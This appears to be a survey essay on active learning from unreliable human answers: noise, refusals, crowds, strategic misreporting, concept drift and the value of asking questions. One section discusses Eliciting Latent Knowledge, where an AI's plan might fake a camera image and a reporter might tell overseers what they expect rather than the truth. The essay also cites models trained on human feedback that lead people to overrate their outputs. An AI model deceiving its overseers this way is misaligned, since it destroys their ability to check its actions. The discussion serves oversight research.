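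Most of the benefit came from having learned the usual pattern of fatigue. Feedback about recent decisions added at most 0.36 points when the person followed that pattern, and up to 0.58 in the tests with an unexpected drop in accuracy. The system gets this feedback only on cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't detect when the radiologist recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to check.

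*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a system that allows both the available experts and their abilities to change during use. In one test, the researchers corrupted the answers of three groups of human annotators so that each group was reliable on only four of ten kinds of image. The system learned to send images to the more suitable groups, and the experts it consulted were right much more often than experts picked at random.

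In these studies, the concept stays fixed while the person changes. Mou and colleagues explicitly assume that the correct diagnosis for a given image is the same all day. A novel case is harder because there may be no record of anyone judging anything like it. Suppose a learner has seen a person judge 1,000 photographs of camels on sand and cows on grass, and get 990 right. It will probably assume, correctly, that the person is also right 99% of the time about camels on grass. A similar system with records of doctors declaring deaths might have assumed 99% accuracy for the first heart surgery patients, before doctors had revised the concept of death. Neither learner could determine from its records whether that accuracy would carry over to the new case.

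The records may also measure the wrong thing. Mozannar and colleagues note that the "correct" diagnosis of an X-ray may be the consensus of three or more radiologists. A person's estimated accuracy is then how often they agree with other people, and it stays high when all of them make the same mistake.

A cautious designer could lower q for any case far from the records, but the learner's own estimate p is usually unreliable there too, so the rule would be comparing two guesses. The deferral loss also allows only two options, the learner's answer or the person's. If neither is likely to be right, postponing the decision might be better, but the designer would have to add that option separately.

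### After the person has decided

Deferring a case to a person gets that case decided but leaves the concept ambiguous for the learner. With c = 0.02, deferring on 1,000 camels on grass adds a total penalty of 20, whereas a learner that kept the person's first answer as a label could classify the other 999 itself.

Training a system to defer can make its classifier less able to learn from the cases it leaves to the human. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a classifier trained with their loss may have a high error rate on these cases, since the loss doesn't reward it for getting them right. They suggest adding a term that encourages the classifier to fit every case, but the loss is then no longer realizable consistent.

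When the learner answers by itself, it gets no human decision to learn from. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) summarizes this tradeoff in automated eye screening, where removing the clinician lets a system screen more patients but deprives it of continual feedback. The learner doesn't refer the bronze camel to a person either, because all four interpretations agree on it and p is 1.

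When a learner uses a human's decisions as feedback, a wrong decision can make it discard the intended interpretation, as a wrong answer to any query can. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) separates consulting an expert from accepting the answer, so the learner can correct the answer before acting on it.

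## Learning from answers that are sometimes wrong

A learner that discards every interpretation an answer contradicts can lose the right one after a single wrong answer. Suppose the teacher means the animal (A) but looks at the wrong photograph and says that a camel on grass is not a "camel". The learner discards A and D. It then asks about a cow on sand, the teacher correctly says "no", and only C is left. The learner is now certain that a camel must stand on sand, so it stops asking questions and never discovers the mistake.

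A safer learner lowers the weight of a contradicted interpretation without removing it. It needs an estimate β of how often the person answers wrongly. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every interpretation that agrees by 1 − β and the weight of every one that disagrees by β, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With a 10% error rate, asking about a camel on grass has these effects:

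| Interpretation | Before asking | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the animal | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| B: the background | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| C: both together | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| D: either one | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

If the teacher answers "yes" to the first question and then "no" to a cow on sand, the weight of A rises to 0.92. If the teacher mistakenly answers "no" to the first question, the weight of A falls to 0.08, but a "yes" when the learner asks again restores all four weights to their starting values. Protecting against wrong answers requires extra questions, because an answer that used to provide one bit of information now provides only 0.53.

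Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, proved that reweighting works well for many sets of interpretations. If questions are chosen in a slightly randomised way, the chance that the learner favours a wrong interpretation after n answers is at most N e^(−λn), where N is the number of interpretations and λ depends on the error rate and the set. The proof requires β to be between the true error rate and one half, so a designer who is unsure of the rate should guess high, although learning slows almost to a halt as β approaches one half.

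### Repeating the question

The learner can also ask each question several times and accept the majority answer. This works if the errors are independent, as they often are when a measuring instrument is slightly unreliable. To be 95% sure that a majority answer is correct, the learner needs 3 answers if each has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 15 at 30%, about 65 at 40% and about 6,800 at 49%.

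A search with several questions needs more repeats, since every majority has to be right. Nowak gives a sufficient number for n₀ questions, an error rate α and a permitted chance of failure δ:

R ≥ ln(n₀/δ) / (½ − α)²

Finding the cut-off for "calf" among 1,000 camels takes ten questions if every answer is correct. If 10% of answers are wrong and we accept a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires asking each question 34 times, for 340 answers in total, while the bound for reweighting is about 100 answers. Both figures are conservative. An exact calculation shows that asking each question seven times is enough. Any method needs at least 18 answers in total, because each answer provides at most 0.53 bits.

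### When the same person repeats the same mistake

*Persistent* errors do not change when the learner asks again. If the teacher has misunderstood the question about a camel on grass, asking it five times produces five "no"s. A learner that treats these answers as independent gives A a weight of about 1 in 74,000 because of a single mistake.

*A Theoretical Analysis of First Heuristics of Crowdsourced Entity Resolution* (2017) suggests asking different people the same question instead. For n items, the majority answer from around log n people is almost certain to be right if they err independently. However, *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (2017) points out that a crowd's combined answer is persistent once the learner has collected it. Asking more people can even make a wrong answer more likely. If each person has a 60% chance of making the same mistake, the majority of 101 people is wrong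 about 98% of the time.

A learner can also ask a different but related question. In entity resolution, the task of working out which records describe the same thing, a learner that doubts the answer to one comparison can compare the record with others from the same group. Similarly, the camel learner could show the teacher photographs of other camels on other lawns. This helps if something about the first photograph misled the teacher, but not if the teacher misunderstood what the learner was asking.

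Golovin and colleagues illustrate how much related evidence the learner needs with a case in which exactly one answer among all the possible questions is wrong, and nobody knows which. The learner can still separate any two interpretations that differ on at least three questions, because at least two of any three answers will be correct. A and C differ only on camels that are not on sand, so the learner can tell them apart with photographs of camels on grass, on snow and on a road, but not with a single photograph of a camel on grass.

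Their method makes a copy of each interpretation for every answer that could be wrong, and groups the copies by interpretation. Generalized binary search can perform very badly on these copies because it uses questions to find out which answer was wrong. Edge cutting, which Golovin and colleagues also use for decisions, only tries to identify the right group. According to *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), this work and a parallel study gave the first methods for persistent errors with a proven limit on how many more questions they need than the best plan.

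### Errors where the learner asks most

People also find some cases harder to label than others. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues assume that a person's label becomes less reliable as a case approaches the boundary of the concept, and is no better than a coin toss at the boundary itself. A learner that halves the age range for "calf" with every question moves closer to that boundary each time, so it asks mostly about the camels that herders find hardest to judge.

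Most people would find a camel on grass easy to judge, though, so they may give fewer wrong answers to questions that separate two distinct concepts than to questions that refine the boundary of one.

Errors near the boundary could hurt a learner because it collects more wrong labels or because each wrong label does more damage there. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested both possibilities on data about breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals, with up to 120 labels. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the course of learning. Uy then simulated errors in up to 30% of the labels, either at random or mostly on difficult cases.

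On the tumour data, errors on difficult cases reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling by about one point more than random errors did, at most of the noise levels tested. There was no reliable difference on the other two datasets. The average advantage never fell below zero, even at 30% noise.

To isolate the second effect, Uy compared errors on difficult cases with random errors that gave the learner about as many wrong labels. The errors on difficult cases did no detectable extra damage, and on the telescope data the learner did slightly better with them than with random errors at two noise levels. This suggests that designers should have difficult cases labelled more carefully before they stop asking about them. But the first 20 labels in each run were always correct, and a separate model decided which cases were difficult, so real annotators' errors could do more damage.

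The results depended more on how success was measured than on which labels were wrong. With correct labels on the telescope data, uncertainty sampling raised the average accuracy across the two classes by 1.1 points. But at a false alarm rate of 10%, the share of real signals it found was 9.2 percentage points lower than with random selection.

If several people are available, the learner can also choose whom to ask. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) estimates the chance of a wrong label from the person's accuracy and the uncertainty of the case, and uses that estimate to decide who labels which case.

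### How much of the saving survives

A learner that chooses its questions can reduce the number of labels it needs from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated error. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, summarise Kääriäinen's 2006 finding that this saving remains when answers are noisy, provided the best possible rule is among the candidates and the answers' error rate stays below some fixed level under one half on every case. Without such a limit on the error rate, the saving can disappear.

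One case is enough for the proof. Suppose people call a certain animal a "camel" either 51% or 49% of the time, and the learner has to find out which. Because there is only one case to ask about, choosing questions cleverly cannot help, and the learner needs the roughly 6,800 answers given above. Halving the gap quadruples that number. In general, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² answers, as it would if it chose its cases at random.

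Kääriäinen showed that the same limit can apply even when the teacher is perfectly consistent, if the teacher's rule is not among the candidates. The learner must then find which of its wrong rules errs less often, which again requires estimating a frequency. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) cites work by Castro and Nowak that also rules out exponential savings in general when noise rises towards one half near the boundary.

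Kääriäinen concluded that nobody should expect such savings in realistic settings. But Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that a smaller saving is available for any set of candidates, even when none is perfect. Compared with random labelling, active learning reduces the main term in the number of labels by a factor proportional to the best candidate's error rate. If that candidate is wrong on 5% of cases, the main term falls to roughly a twentieth, ignoring constants. Earlier results had an extra factor, such as the disagreement coefficient, that could cancel the benefit. The number of labels still grows as 1/ε², so Hanneke's result does not contradict the lower bounds.

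Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy recover the exponential saving by letting the learner abstain for a penalty slightly below 0.5, the average loss of a random guess. For the 51% animal, a learner that abstains at a penalty of 0.49 does as well as the best rule without asking anything. Their general result covers both noisy answers and a missing rule. But the bound on the number of labels contains the factor 1/p², where p is the difference between 0.5 and the penalty. At a penalty of 0.49 this factor is 10,000, so the theorem guarantees a practical saving only when the tolerated error is very small.

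### When the person may say "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can decline to answer instead of guessing. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) showed that a learner can use these refusals as evidence. The paper assumes that people decline more often, or at least no less often, as a case gets closer to the boundary.

Suppose the cut-off for "calf" lies somewhere between birth and four years. The learner asks repeatedly about camels aged one, two and three. If herders decline significantly more often at two than at one, the cut-off must be closer to two than to one, so the learner can rule out ages below one. It can also rule out those ages if the herders who do answer mostly say "calf" at one. Either result removes a quarter of the range, so the learner acts on whichever becomes clear first and repeats the process on what is left. The method does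 not require knowing in advance how often the herders decline or make mistakes.

Refusals are much less harmful than wrong answers because they give the learner no false information. Yan and colleagues compare a person who never errs but declines more and more often near the boundary with one who always answers but replaces the same share of answers with coin tosses. The learner needs around ε^(−γ) questions with the first person and around ε^(−2γ) with the second, where ε is the tolerance and γ describes how quickly the replies improve away from the boundary. With γ = 1 and a tolerance of 1%, that is about 100 questions versus about 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

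The refusals help only if their rate changes near the boundary. If herders decline 68% of the time at every age in the remaining range, the learner has to rely on their labels. The analysis also treats repeated replies as independent, so with real people the learner would have to ask different herders or show different camels of about the same age.

Someone may also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to the boundary. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) considers people with a blind spot, a kind of case they cannot label, and adapts the choice of questions to each person's unknown rate of refusal. If "I don't know" is an equally likely reply about a camel on grass under all four interpretations, it doesn't help the camel learner choose between them. If the reply is unlikely under all four, the teacher may have something else in mind.

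When there are more than two possible labels, a person can give a partial answer. *Candidate labeling for crowd learning* (Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez, 2018) lets each annotator name several labels and splits one vote equally among them. Someone who can't tell a llama from an alpaca can still rule out a camel. In one set of simulations, five annotators who could name several labels were together as accurate as ten or more who had to pick one.

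### Crowds with a few trusted labels

A majority vote fails when most of the crowd is unreliable. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a share α of the labellers is always right and that the others may answer in any way, including coordinating their mistakes. The learner can also put a few *golden queries* to an expert who is never wrong.

If 40% of the labellers are perfect, one golden query is enough. When at least 70% of the crowd agree on a case, the majority must be right, because the perfect labellers always vote together and are too many to be in the remaining 30%. If the learner finds a case with less agreement, it asks the expert and drops everyone who answered wrongly. This removes more than 30% of the crowd but none of the perfect labellers, who then make up more than 57% of those left and remain a majority from then on.

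With a smaller share α of perfect labellers, the learner may need up to 2/α golden queries, or 20 if one labeller in ten is perfect. Larger training sets do not require more golden queries. The number of ordinary labels per example also stays constant, whereas with plain majority voting it grows with the logarithm of the number of examples.

If no labeller is perfect, the whole crowd may make the same mistake. The expert will not catch it, because the expert sees only cases where the crowd disagrees.

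### People with a stake in the result

Some people give wrong answers deliberately. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied people who misreport their preferences to influence an AI system trained on their choices between pairs of its outputs. They proved that with an existing method for combining preferences, one dishonest person out of k can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. That person gains influence over the rest by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including them, cares about.

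A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options.

They therefore settle for a method that leaves little to gain from lying. It estimates how much each person values each feature, takes the median across people, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat off. If five people value a feature at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last reports 100 instead, the average rises from 3 to 22 but the median stays at 3. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each person makes more comparisons, provided the comparisons cover all the features well and the system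 can adjust each feature independently.

Nobody has a reason to lie in a yes-or-no vote on a single photograph, since a false vote can only help the answer the voter doesn't want. But people can have a reason to lie when a learner generalises from their answers to other cases. Under the starting weights, if the learner trusts the answer completely, a "no" about the cow on sand raises the probability that a camel on grass counts as a "camel" from 0.5 to 0.67, and a "yes" lowers it to 0.25. A trader who wants to sell camels that live on grass therefore has a reason to say "no" about the cow, whatever the trader thinks "camel" means.

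## How people judge cases unlike those they know

The methods for handling wrong answers assume that a right answer exists and that people can usually give it. Either assumption may fail when a case is as new to the person as to the learner. Doctors faced such a case with the first patient whose heart had stopped but who had a good chance of recovery.

Most of the evidence about such judgements comes from simpler tasks, such as sorting web pages, coloured dots and blood cells. These experiments show several ways people's answers shift, but not how far they would shift on a case as strange as the heart patient's.

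### Concepts that change during labelling

*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) defines "concept evolution" as changes in what a person means by a category while labelling examples of it. In *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016), a talk that covers this work, Amershi reports a test of how common it is. Nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed the labels of about 37 pages.

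For six of the nine experts, these changes went significantly more often in one direction, either from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. Random slips should produce about as many changes each way, so these experts' standards had probably moved. A learner could instead assume that each label had a 10% chance of being a random slip, and respond by asking again. A majority vote over several sessions would then mix labels from different versions of the concept.

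Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, structured labelling, lets people sort examples into named groups within "yes" and "no". Someone labelling pages about cats might put lions in one group and cat posters in another. If they later decide that lions count, they can move the whole group at once. According to Amershi, people who had this option revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently. The groups would help a camel learner too, because a person who groups all the statues together points out a distinction that the learner's four interpretations leave out.

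After someone revises a concept, the learner's old labels may be out of date. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes finding the stored cases that a revision affects, relabelling them automatically where the new definition allows it, and having people label a selection of the rest. For example, if a farm decides that "camel" excludes statues, a program can relabel photographs that already carry a "statue" tag, but if the farm also excludes sick animals, which have no such tag, someone has to look at the photographs.

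### When the mix of questions changes the answers

People may also apply a concept differently depending on what else they have just seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the scale throughout for one group, while for the other that share fell to 6% after the first 200 dots. The first group judged the dots the same way at the end as at the start, but the second began to call dots blue that it had earlier called "not blue".

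The first study had only 21 participants, but larger studies found the same effect. It appeared in people who knew that blue dots would become rarer, people told to be consistent, and people competing for a cash bonus for consistency. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

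Studies of baggage screening had found the opposite, that screeners miss more weapons when weapons are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, reproduced both effects in the same 51 people by cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When told after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are saying "no" and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms.

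Feedback can't be the whole explanation. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. The students got feedback only during practice, but they knew what share of the cells was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and the majority answer of seven students was wrong even more often. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor doubt that concepts always widen when clear examples become rare. They cite studies in which judgements of women's body size shifted in this way but judgements of men's did not, and a finding that the effect shrinks or disappears if the rare examples become more extreme. That finding suggests that people judge a case partly by its place in the range they have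 seen.

None of these experiments used questions chosen by an active learner, so applying their results to one is an inference. A learner looking for the cut-off for "calf" shows herders camels from an ever narrower range of ages, with hardly any clear calves or clear adults. It can't give feedback, because it doesn't know the answers. If the herders judge each camel partly by comparison with the others, they may call the younger half of any narrow range "calves". The learner would then find a cut-off near the middle of whatever range it showed them. The effect could be weaker than in the dot experiments, or different, because clear examples of "not blue" remained common in those experiments.

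One remedy is to mix in familiar cases and tell people the right answers to those. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Of the unlabelled cells, 20% were cancerous. One image in three came from a separate set with known answers, and people received feedback on these. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

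With the unbalanced feedback, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and image classifiers trained on those answers missed 24%. The researchers reduced the misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms, by asking for probabilities and then correcting them with this formula:

ln[ p′ / (1 − p′) ] = a · ln[ p / (1 − p) ] + b

Here p is the original estimate, p′ is the corrected one, and a and b come from comparing past estimates with known answers. In one set of combined estimates, about 75% of the images rated near 36% showed cancer, and with a = 1 and b = 1.67 the formula turns 36% into 75%. The researchers had to correct the crowd's average, because correcting each person's estimates separately left the crowd missing more than half of the cancers.

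The correction was possible only because specialists had already labelled the feedback images. The camel learner can mix in camels on sand and cows on grass to remind people of clear cases, but nobody has the correct label for a case that is new to everyone.

### Disagreements that last

Even if each person's concept stays fixed, different people may have different concepts. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that active learning usually assumes each case has one true label and a teacher who provides it without error. They distinguish errors from human label variation, which means plausible differences in labels that don't come from mistakes. Researchers have found that people label the same items differently even in tasks that seem objective, such as identifying parts of speech.

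Screening out people who disagree does not solve this problem. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) note in *Revolt* that labelling guidelines are often incomplete even for simple concepts, so honest workers interpret them differently, and screening may reject their work. A learner that trusts a labeller less each time they disagree with the majority would also penalise these honest differences in interpretation.

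A majority vote can also produce a concept that few people hold. Suppose 45% of herders use "camel" for the animal, 45% for the sandy background, and 10% only for the two together. Then 55% would say "no" to a camel on grass, and 55% would say "no" to a cow on sand. Of the three interpretations, only the one requiring both animal and background fits both majority answers, yet just 10% of herders hold it.

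Gruber and colleagues therefore suggest storing the spread of answers, such as 45% "yes" and 55% "no", and choosing whom to ask as well as what to ask about. Besides the spread for each photograph, the learner here needs to know which answers came from the same person. For example, a herder who says "yes" to the camel on grass and "no" to the cow on sand has given a complete and consistent account of A.

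It also matters whether a split comes from errors or from lasting disagreement. When a split is nearly even, finding out which side is larger can take thousands of answers. If the minority made mistakes, those answers show what everyone means, but if the two sides mean different things, the answers show only which side is slightly larger. Asking people for their reasons can help distinguish errors from disagreement. Gruber and colleagues describe a method in which annotators explain their labels and then judge in a second round whether each explanation is valid. They also cite evidence that people who choose the same label may explain it differently, as A and C would for a camel on sand.

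The learner still can't tell from this which concept to follow. The gate to the desert has to open or stay shut for everyone, so somebody must decide whose meaning applies there, even with a more accurate count of the herders' opinions.

### When people cannot see what matters

In other cases, people agree on what a concept means but can't observe whether it applies. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a building full of complicated machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted pictures look good. Under some of those plans, a thief may take the diamond while the camera shows a fake.

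The AI's prediction may depend on the fact that someone will tamper with the camera, so the designers want to train a "reporter" that reads this fact from the AI's internal computation. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Two kinds of reporter fit all these examples. The "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, while the "human simulator" gives the answer a person would give after watching the video.

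These reporters are rival interpretations in the same sense as A and B, except that they disagree only where people would be wrong. Querying a person about such a case therefore shifts weight toward the human simulator. The person sees a diamond on the screen and says it is safe, as the human simulator predicts. If the learner starts with equal weights and assumes that people are wrong 10% of the time, the direct translator's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 after one such answer and to about 0.01 after two. Better cameras and more attentive people would help, but Christiano and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable AI could find plans that defeat these measures too.

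Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting the answer in light of what the person believed. They start from a real example in which a simulated robot hand was learning to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they gave positive feedback. Given information about what these people believed, the learner could infer that they value grasping and reward that instead of positioning the hand in front of the ball.

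Their model describes each outcome by a set of features. It assumes that the person values an outcome by adding up the values of its features, each multiplied by how strongly it is present:

true value = Σ s(f) · v(f)

feedback = Σ b(f) · v(f)

Here v(f) is how much the person values feature f, s(f) is how strongly the feature is actually present, and b(f) is how strongly the person believes it is present. The learner is given the beliefs and the feedback and has to infer the values from them.

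In the diamond example, suppose the two features are "the camera shows a diamond" and "the diamond is there". People who trust the camera believe either both or neither. If they give a score of 1 for both and 0 for neither, the learner can infer that the values of the two features add up to 1, but not how much each contributes, since people might care only about the diamond or only about the picture. So even with exact information about what everyone believed, the learner can't determine how much a picture without a diamond is worth.

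The designers could remove the ambiguity by also asking people to score a scene in which they know that the camera is faulty and the diamond is gone. A score of 0 would mean that the picture has no value by itself. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity always disappears when each possible combination of features is a weighted sum of the combinations that people believe they are seeing. An obvious case of tampering may therefore be a more informative query than a subtle one that people would misjudge.

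Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, or even list the features the person uses. They show that a broader model can be enough if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows, and they suggest building one from large pretrained models. Their paper is theoretical, so whether such a model would capture real people's mistakes is an open question.

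### What the machine tells the person

A person's answer can also depend on how the machine hands over the case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with conservation data by varying whether people knew that the AI had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. People were most accurate when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction. This makes sense because a system defers on the cases where its prediction is least reliable.

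Hiding the prediction is even more important when the learner will keep the answer as evidence. Suppose a person is wrong 10% of the time when judging alone, but accepts the learner's prediction half the time. If the prediction is wrong, the person's answer will be wrong 55% of the time. The learner would then usually get its own mistake back and count it as independent support.

Even a question without a suggestion can make people less careful later. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered an assistant's clarifying questions accepted more of its faulty recommendations. If a learner asks a person about a concept, that person may therefore check its results less carefully when asked to approve them.

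When people can't see enough to judge, an AI assistant could point out something they can check, such as a disconnected camera cable. But Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study in which language models trained on human feedback led people with little time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs. Assistance is therefore safer when it gives people evidence they can verify than when it gives them a conclusion. It also can't settle a disagreement about what a word should mean, because there may be no further fact to point out.

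### Letting people leave a case open

If people can reply only "yes" or "no", a guess looks the same as a considered answer. In a study of suspicious emails, *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024), one group of participants gave fewer than 50% correct labels in most rounds. The paper suggests they may have been labelling difficult cases at random. Taking people's confidence into account helped collect more correct labels.

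Yan and colleagues showed that "I don't know" can mark the boundary of a concept, but on a novel case it may mean either that the person can't see the relevant facts or that the concept doesn't yet cover the case. If people had a separate reply for the second meaning, such as "not settled", the learner could set those cases aside and look for a clearer photograph when the person can't see the facts.

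In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts wrote a codebook, a set of definitions for language models to follow when labelling data. When the experts couldn't agree on a case, they set it aside and returned to it after other cases had made the codebook clearer. The researchers also had several language models label the same data, and used the models' disagreements to decide which definitions the experts should spend their limited time on.

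A learner can use the open cases only if they stay in its data. For *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four annotators labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy, and could mark uncertain ones "borderline". The researchers then kept only texts whose majority label would stay the same even if the annotator who had marked the text "borderline" chose the other label. This was reasonable for checking a classifier against reliable labels. A learner that did the same would discard the cases where its concept most needs work, and its tests would no longer show how it handles them.

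If people answer "not settled" about an unfamiliar animal waiting at the gate, the farm still needs a provisional rule, such as keeping the gate shut. The learner should not record that precaution as evidence that the animal isn't a camel.

### Discussion and time to think

One reason people change their answers after discussing a case is that someone points out a detail they had missed. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts separately, then discussed their disagreements and resolved nearly all of them. Of the labels that changed, 69.3% changed in the same direction. The paper takes this as a sign that contradictions in the texts are hard to find and that not everyone catches them at first. Missed details therefore seem to be the main reason the experts changed their labels.

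For *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), four annotators judged whether one concept was required for the other in each of 973 pairs. They were unanimous on only 22% of the pairs, compared with the 12.5% expected from coin tosses. They then discussed the other 759 pairs, which took about four minutes each and 50 hours in all. During the discussions, they adopted a new scale, from "always" to "not necessary", and agreed that only "always" would count as "required". The agreement they reached therefore depended partly on a rule they made after giving their first answers.

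Individuals can also work out a concept by themselves. For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five content moderation experts, who typically refined their definitions by looking at borderline images. The researchers built a tool to support this. For a concept like "healthy food", the tool finds groups of images that are unclear for the same reason, such as salads with creamy dressing. The user labels them and explains any disagreement with the classifier, perhaps adding that a light drizzle is acceptable. A language model then rewrites the definition for the classifier to use.

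Nine people each had two 90-minute sessions, one with the tool and one in which they searched for borderline images themselves. The table shows how well the classifier matched each group's own labels on 200 new images, measured by F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. "Paid to play" refers to images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment.

| Concept and method | F1 before deliberation | F1 after |
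|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, with the tool | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, own searches | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, with the tool | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, own searches | 0.82 | 0.79 |

People spent about 45 minutes of each session working out their definition. The gains from the tool are encouraging, but nine people are too few for a precise comparison. People tried an average of 7.3 searches and often kept returning to one kind of difficulty, such as healthy food served with fried food. One participant said they didn't know where the borderline of their own definition was. This is a reason not to rely on people to find counterexamples unaided, since someone who finds none may have looked for only one kind.

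### Reporting a meaning or making one

On one view, a person who thinks carefully about a new case discovers what they meant all along. On another, they make a choice that their earlier use of the word left open, as physicists did when they separated temperature from the feeling of warmth. The difference affects what a learner should do with the person's answer. If the answer reflects an existing meaning, the learner can apply it to old cases and treat conflicting labels as mistakes. If it creates a new meaning, the earlier labels may have been correct at the time, and whoever is responsible for the concept has to decide whether the change applies to those labels.

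The experts looking for contradictions fit the first view fairly well, and the annotators who invented a new scale fit the second. The evidence from Wang and colleagues is harder to interpret. They did not ask anyone to work on the same concept twice, because the first session would have fixed the person's boundary and biased the second. We would expect this effect if people were making the concept as they went, but someone who had discovered a meaning would remember it too.

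Before any deliberation, Wang and colleagues' classifier for healthy food used only a short description of the concept. People who had done their own searches agreed that about 73% of the images it accepted showed healthy food, but people who had used the tool agreed on only 33%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the participants. But everyone labelled these images after their session, so the tool's borderline examples may also have made people stricter. There was no similar gap for "paid to play", and the study is too small to separate the two explanations.

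If a learner's questions can shape people's concept, the order in which it asks them matters. A designer could test for this by showing the same borderline cases to similar groups of people in different orders. If the groups end up with the same concept, the learner can treat their answers as reports of a concept they already had. If they don't, the learner's choice of order has partly determined the meaning. A question that looks efficient because it splits the possible interpretations evenly may then also push people towards one of them.

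A learner can take precautions without knowing which view is right. It can store each answer with the date, the person's reason and the cases the person had just seen. If the meaning of "dead" later changes, someone can find the answers that relied on a stopped heart and reconsider only those.

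## When a question is worth its cost

Answering questions takes people's time, and so does keeping the answers in a form that someone can revise later. A learner should therefore sometimes go without. The *value of information* puts the benefit of a question and its cost on one scale:

value = expected loss if the learner acts now − expected loss if it acts after the answer − query cost

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes how an agent can estimate the middle term. The agent draws a possible intention from its current beliefs, simulates the answer a person with that intention would give, updates its beliefs, and works out how well it could then act. It averages the results over many draws.

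Given its current weights, the camel learner has a 50% chance of being wrong about a camel on grass. If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, following the teacher's answer cuts that chance to 10%. When a mistake costs 1, this saves an average of 0.4 per photograph. A question that costs 2 isn't worth asking about a single photograph, but it is worth asking if more than five camels on grass are still to come.

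A question has no value if no answer would change what the learner does. Suppose the learner at the desert gate gives a weight of 0.95 to "camel" for the animal in front of it, and both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1. If the teacher says "not a camel", the weight falls only to 0.68, so the learner opens the gate anyway. The question would have yielded 0.12 bits of information without reducing the expected loss. Now suppose that letting a cow out carries a loss of 100 and keeping a camel in carries a loss of 1. Without asking, the learner does best to keep the gate shut, at an expected loss of 0.95. Asking lowers the expected loss to about 0.6, because a reply of "camel" makes it safe enough to open the gate.

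In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticize fixed confidence thresholds mainly for treating these two situations alike. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, they had language models weigh the expected gain from a question against the user's effort. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives without any tuning.

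As with information gain, scoring questions one at a time can miss a useful pair. With equal costs, one answer of "not a camel" would leave the gate open, but two would shut it. The first question scores zero because its answer can't change the decision by itself, so the learner never asks it.

### One answer or a thousand decisions

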